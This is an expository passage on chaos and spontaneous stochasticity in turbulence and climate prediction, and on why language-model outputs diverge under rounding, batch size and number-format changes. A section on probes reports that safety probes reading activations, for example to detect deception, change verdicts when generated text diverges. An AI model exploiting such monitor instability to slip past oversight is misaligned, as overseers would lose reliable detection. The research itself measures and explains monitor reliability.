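The closest test so far is Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev's *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025). They kept the form of the three-dimensional equations but allowed only a sparse set of wavelengths, whose spacing grows by a factor of 1.618 at each step. From a rough starting state, the velocities kept a finite spread as the Reynolds number rose, and the spread was the same for noise settings that differed by a factor of 10,000. From a smooth starting state, the equations without viscosity became singular at time 0.11 in the model's units. As the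 Reynolds number rose, all runs approached a single outcome at time 0.075, before the singularity, but not at time 0.2, after it. A flow that starts smooth may therefore stay predictable until it becomes rough.

*RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025) compared three versions of a shell model with different small-scale damping and noise, and found the same large-scale statistics in all three. These results support the claim that the details of the noise don't matter, but they all come from simplified models. Ortiz and colleagues note that nobody had tested the full three-dimensional equations for spontaneous stochasticity, even numerically.

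Such a test would need large sets of runs at several Reynolds numbers (Re), to see whether the spread approaches a fixed shape. The number of grid points grows as Re^(9/4), so a tenfold increase in Re requires about 180 times as many. Going from Re = 500 to the value for the lower atmosphere would require about five trillion times as many.

A laboratory test may be easier with a chain of pendula than with a fluid. Tuteri and Freitas (2026), in *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, simulated a chain of rigid pendula in which each link has half the length and half the mass of the one before. Energy supplied to the largest links passed down to the smallest, much as it does in turbulence. Thermal noise spread the other way and reached the largest links within a fraction of their period. One could build the chain mechanically or as an electrical circuit. No experimenter could start it twice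 from exactly the same state, but they could still test the theory by making the starting errors smaller. If the theory is right, the time until two runs diverge should stop increasing once those errors are small enough.

### Trajectories and statistics

These models still have a well-defined distribution of outcomes. Bandak and colleagues used two kinds of noise that vary differently with eddy size, and as the Reynolds number rose, the velocities approached the same distribution with both. In ordinary chaos, a system's statistics stop depending on its starting state only after a long time. In the shell model, some statistics, such as the ratio of the velocities at neighbouring eddy sizes, reached their long-run form as soon as the front of randomness had passed.

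Lorenz's three equations show how an average can be certain when the trajectory is not. X, Y and Z stay bounded, so over a long time the average rate of change of any smooth function of them must be zero. Applying this to X² shows that the average of X² equals the average of XY. Applying it to Z shows that the average of XY equals 8/3 times the average of Z. Therefore

average of X² = (8/3) × average of Z

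for every trajectory, whatever its starting point. A rounding error in the fourth digit changes the direction in which the fluid is turning at time 50, but it has no effect on this relation.

Lorenz (1963) wrote that the statistics of turbulence are often regular, but that a weather forecaster has to predict details such as the positions of individual cyclones. Lorenz (1975) defined climate as the statistics of a collection of possible states, and climate prediction as predicting how those statistics change. Whether it rains in Paris on a given day ten years from now depends on details that nobody can measure, but the average July rainfall there over thirty years depends much less on those details and much more on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air.

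Forecasts of probability lie between these cases. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains. Eyink and Goldenfeld argue that forecasting such probabilities is the proper goal for classical systems, as it is in quantum mechanics. Forecasters can still check these probabilities, because it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain.

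To get the probabilities right, a model has to reproduce the effects of the eddies it leaves out. Bandak and colleagues expect climate models to still need random terms even with grids as fine as one kilometre. The exact source of the randomness may not matter much. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) finds that the growth of uncertainty soon becomes largely insensitive to the level of microscopic noise. It also cites analyses in which popular AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. A model with this flaw could be too confident about next week's weather even if it predicts tomorrow's well.

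An average is predictable only if the system visits all its typical states within the averaging time. If a climate had two metastable states, such as one with a strong ocean current and one without, its thirty-year average would depend on which state it was in. A rare fluctuation could then change the average by moving the climate from one state to the other.

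## Neural networks: rounding errors that change the text

Lorenz's repeated weather run diverged from the original because he had typed in rounded numbers. Language models also round their numbers, and two runs of the same model on the same prompt can round them differently. Their outputs often diverge partway through, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice.

### From a rounding error to a different word

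Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, since (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

Most of a model's computation is adding up thousands of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on the type of GPU and the shape of the calculation, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Servers usually process requests in batches, so the batch size can change the order of the additions for each request. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), concluded that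 identical requests get different answers mainly because load, and hence batch size, varies. Changing the number format also affects the output, because it changes how each result is rounded.

Suppose the two most likely next tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.00. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20 and the program must break the tie by a fixed rule. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant bits, which is enough to keep the two logits distinct. The model may therefore produce different tokens in the two formats. It computes every later token from the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it.

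Let z(v) be the logit of token v in one run, e(v) the amount by which a second run's logit differs, and w the first run's top token. Leaving exact ties aside, the second run chooses a different token if and only if some token v satisfies

e(v) − e(w) > z(w) − z(v).

For the runner-up, the right-hand side is the logit margin. An error that shifts both logits equally cancels out.

### Small margins, not large errors

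Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared greedy outputs in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs in one format were identical, but 49 to 100 per cent of the outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and the task. TinyLlama, a model with 22 layers and 1.1 billion weights, gave different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems.

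Every TinyLlama run contained rounding errors. The difference between the formats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers and ended at about 0.026 per logit. Du and colleagues compared the step at which texts diverged with matching steps in texts that agreed:

| Average for TinyLlama | Texts that diverged | Texts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the last layer's activations | 1.02 | 1.14 |
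| Difference in all logits together | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Logit margin | 0.039 | 5.7 |

Part of this contrast is automatic, because the condition above allows a flip only where the margin is smaller than the difference between two errors. The more informative result is that the errors were no larger where the texts diverged. They also pointed no more strongly from one candidate token towards the other, which Du and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test of equivalence in two models. So looking for unusually large errors inside the network would not reveal where the text is about to change.

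They then tried to make the two formats agree, using FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant digits:

| Change | Identical texts (TinyLlama, mathematics) |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Round logits to multiples of 0.001 before comparing them | 41% |
| Recompute the logits in FP32 if the margin is below 0.001 | 63% |
| Recompute the logits in FP32 at every step | 60% |
| Recompute the last normalization step in FP32 as well | 44% |
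| Do all arithmetic in FP32, with weights stored in 16 bits | 88% |
| Use FP32 for both arithmetic and weights | 100% |

Rounding the logits doesn't help because the two formats compute different values, typically much further apart than 0.001. Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing the whole vocabulary. Recomputing at every step did slightly worse because it also changed logits where the runs already agreed, causing new flips. Extra precision in part of the calculation can therefore reduce agreement, even though full precision throughout produces complete agreement. The remaining 12-point gap in agreement comes from the stored weights, which BF16 and FP16 round differently, producing two slightly different models.

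The selective repair gave no benefit with eight requests in a batch, and it gained only one point when every layer used 8-bit numbers.

Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of the additions, so that three kinds of GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model to widen its margins. The share of texts that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

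Some differences between runs come from changes in the prompt rather than from rounding. Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the date, and Cooper and colleagues found that tests spread over two days could produce apparent hardware differences for up to 38 per cent of prompts.

### What rounding does to probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect deception or misuse. Developers usually train a probe with one batch size and number format and then use it with others. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The probes were trained to recognize spam or the sentiment of film reviews, and Khatri compared their classifications between runs.

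Changing only the batch size in BF16 changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of inputs. By token 20, the two runs were on different tokens for 25 per cent of them. In FP32 no text diverged. Over all changes of batch size and format, the share of probe verdicts that changed was:

| Where the probe reads | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.07% | 0.11% |
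| Token 5 | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| Token 10 | 0.13% | 7.5% |
| Token 20 | 0.15% | 12.9% |

Both runs had the same prompt, so the first row groups inputs by whether their texts diverged later. The probe's verdicts changed mostly because the two runs had produced different words. While the words matched, the effect of rounding hardly increased between token 5 and token 20. Within the network, errors grew by only about 1 per cent per layer.

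Most of these changes cancel out in average accuracy. At token 20, 2.8 per cent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, because 6,671 verdicts switched one way and 6,813 the other. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their tasks are harder and their margins smaller.

### Three regimes for tiny changes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to much smaller disturbances. They shifted a prompt's token embeddings by a small distance ε and divided the resulting change in the final activations by ε. In FP32 they found three regimes:

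- **Stable:** shifts below about 10⁻¹⁰ vanish in the rounding, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** slightly larger shifts make the output jump, by an amount that hardly depends on their direction.
- **Signal-dominated:** shifts of around 0.1 change the output most in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

In BF16 the boundaries move to larger shifts, and in 64-bit arithmetic to smaller ones.

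In the chaotic regime, the ratio of output change to input shift could exceed a million, which Islam and colleagues attribute to explosive amplification. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Once a shift changes how a single number rounds, the output moves by about the usual rounding error, however small the shift was. A jump of 10⁻⁴ after a shift of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a ratio of a million, and the same jump after a shift a tenth as large gives ten million. A Lyapunov exponent, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the initial difference once that difference is small. Islam and colleagues' averaging experiment also supports the rounding explanation. Averaging over about 100 slightly different inputs reduced one ratio from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 expected without rounding errors.

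On ordinary prompts these jumps barely changed the logit margin. Islam and colleagues then constructed a near-tie and tested a grid of about 40,000 inputs around it. Neighbouring inputs gave different winning tokens about 16 per cent of the time, and the winners formed about 800 separate patches. They suggest that this instability explains many failures of multi-agent systems, but they didn't test that claim, since they measured only single passes through a model.

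### A feedback loop that is chaotic

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found true chaos in a modified loop. The loop averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this "soft token" back as the next input instead of choosing one token. Soft Thinking, an experimental reasoning method, does something similar. Jones varied the temperature, which divides the logits before they become probabilities, and added a constant vector to the activations. Depending on these settings, the loop either settled into a repeating cycle or became chaotic, with Lyapunov exponents of up to 0.64 per step in a model with 70 billion weights.

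To first order, each step multiplies a small difference between two inputs by

(1/T) × C × J.

The matrix J describes how the network's final activations respond to its input, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. If one token has nearly all the probability, C is close to zero and differences die out. If several tokens with different embeddings share the probability, a small change in their logits moves the average embedding a long way. At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T shrinks every difference. Chaos therefore appears at intermediate temperatures.

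Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The text diverged in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their Lyapunov exponents. With an exponent of 0.3, for instance, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to grow to 1 per cent. When the shapes of the calculations stayed fixed, the two runs of every loop were identical.

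In BF16, nearly all loops separated within two steps, including the periodic ones. This is probably because Jones counted a 1 per cent difference as separation, and Khatri's measurements show that changing the batch size in BF16 can move activations that far by itself.

The printed text can also repeat exactly while the underlying probabilities remain chaotic. In one set of 182 chaotic loops, 65 repeated the same cycle of most likely tokens for 2,000 steps, though their probabilities never settled into a cycle.

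### Chaos or a threshold crossed once

Ordinary generation differs from this loop because it feeds back a whole token. If both runs choose the same token, their next inputs are identical and the errors in the logits disappear. The context also grows with each token, whereas each soft token in Jones's loop replaces the last. Some errors survive in ordinary generation because models store activations from earlier tokens and reuse them. When Du and colleagues recomputed the diverging step from scratch, 25 of the 59 flips disappeared, so those flips depended on stored errors. But Khatri's rates for matching text are nearly constant, which suggests that such errors do not grow quickly.

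The benefit of greater precision depends strongly on whether errors grow chaotically or matter only when they cross a threshold. In a chaotic system with exponent λ, making the error r times smaller delays divergence by (ln r)/λ steps. If instead the error stays the same size and the text changes only when a margin falls below it, the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to the error, provided that margins near zero are evenly spread. Making the error r times smaller then makes the average wait for a flip r times as long. This is weakest-link failure, because the text changes if even its smallest margin falls below the error.

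The evidence favours the threshold as the explanation for the first changed token. FP16 errors are one eighth as large as BF16 errors, and Khatri found that changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 3.6 per cent of texts in FP16, against 25 per cent in BF16. Longer texts are a stronger test, and Cooper and colleagues summarize work by Jiayi Yuan and colleagues in which reasoning models in BF16 diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. With FP32 arithmetic, fewer than 3.4 per cent of problems diverged. FP32 errors are about 65,000 times smaller than BF16 errors, but if errors grew exponentially with an exponent of 0.3 per token, this would delay divergence by only 37 tokens, too little to keep long answers identical.

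Less is known about what happens after the first flip. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly disturbed the embeddings of prompts and found that nearby runs separated in irregular jumps while their activations stayed bounded. They interpret this as a sign of chaos, but tokens that flip at small margins would also produce jumps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation as unmeasured. The exponent is also hard to define for text, because its definition requires the initial difference to shrink to zero, and two different texts must differ by at least one token.

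### What changes besides the wording

Different wording often leads to the same result. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in BF16 and FP16 on 164 coding problems and tested the programs it wrote. The two versions of a program differed in their text for 74 per cent of the problems, but gave the same test result for 97.6 per cent. TinyLlama's test results agreed on every problem, but this means little because it solved only about one of them.

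Mathematics answers were less stable in one model. The last column below shows how often correctness would change if the two formats' answers were unrelated but had the same accuracy:

| Model and task | Correct answers | Changed correctness | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, programs | 50% and 52% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 27% and 28% | 19% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | about 66% | 2% | 45% |

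Of the 19 mathematics problems whose results changed for Qwen2.5-3B, nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the total number of correct answers differed by one. Similarly, a chaotic system's statistics can stay nearly the same when its trajectory changes. Gains and losses cancel less reliably in small tests. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a set of contest problems varied by up to 9 percentage points across hardware and batch settings.

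The table suggests that answers change most where a model is unsure of them, although three cases are too few to establish this. Jones's results with Soft Thinking fit the same pattern. When Qwen2.5-0.5B added two-digit numbers, a different batch layout changed 56 per cent of its answers at a temperature where it was usually wrong, and none at a temperature where it answered 90 of 96 correctly. In another test where the model's accuracy was poor, Jones began every soft step by resetting the stored activations and logits to those of a reference run. This cut the share of changed answers from 47 to 0.8 per cent, so most of the changes came from errors carried over from earlier steps.

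Length limits also affect whether the batch layout changes an answer. Jones ran three reasoning models twice on school mathematics problems, sampling tokens in the ordinary way and changing the batch layout but not the random numbers. The layout changed 132 answers, all on problems where at least one run reached a length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, none of the 477 answers changed.
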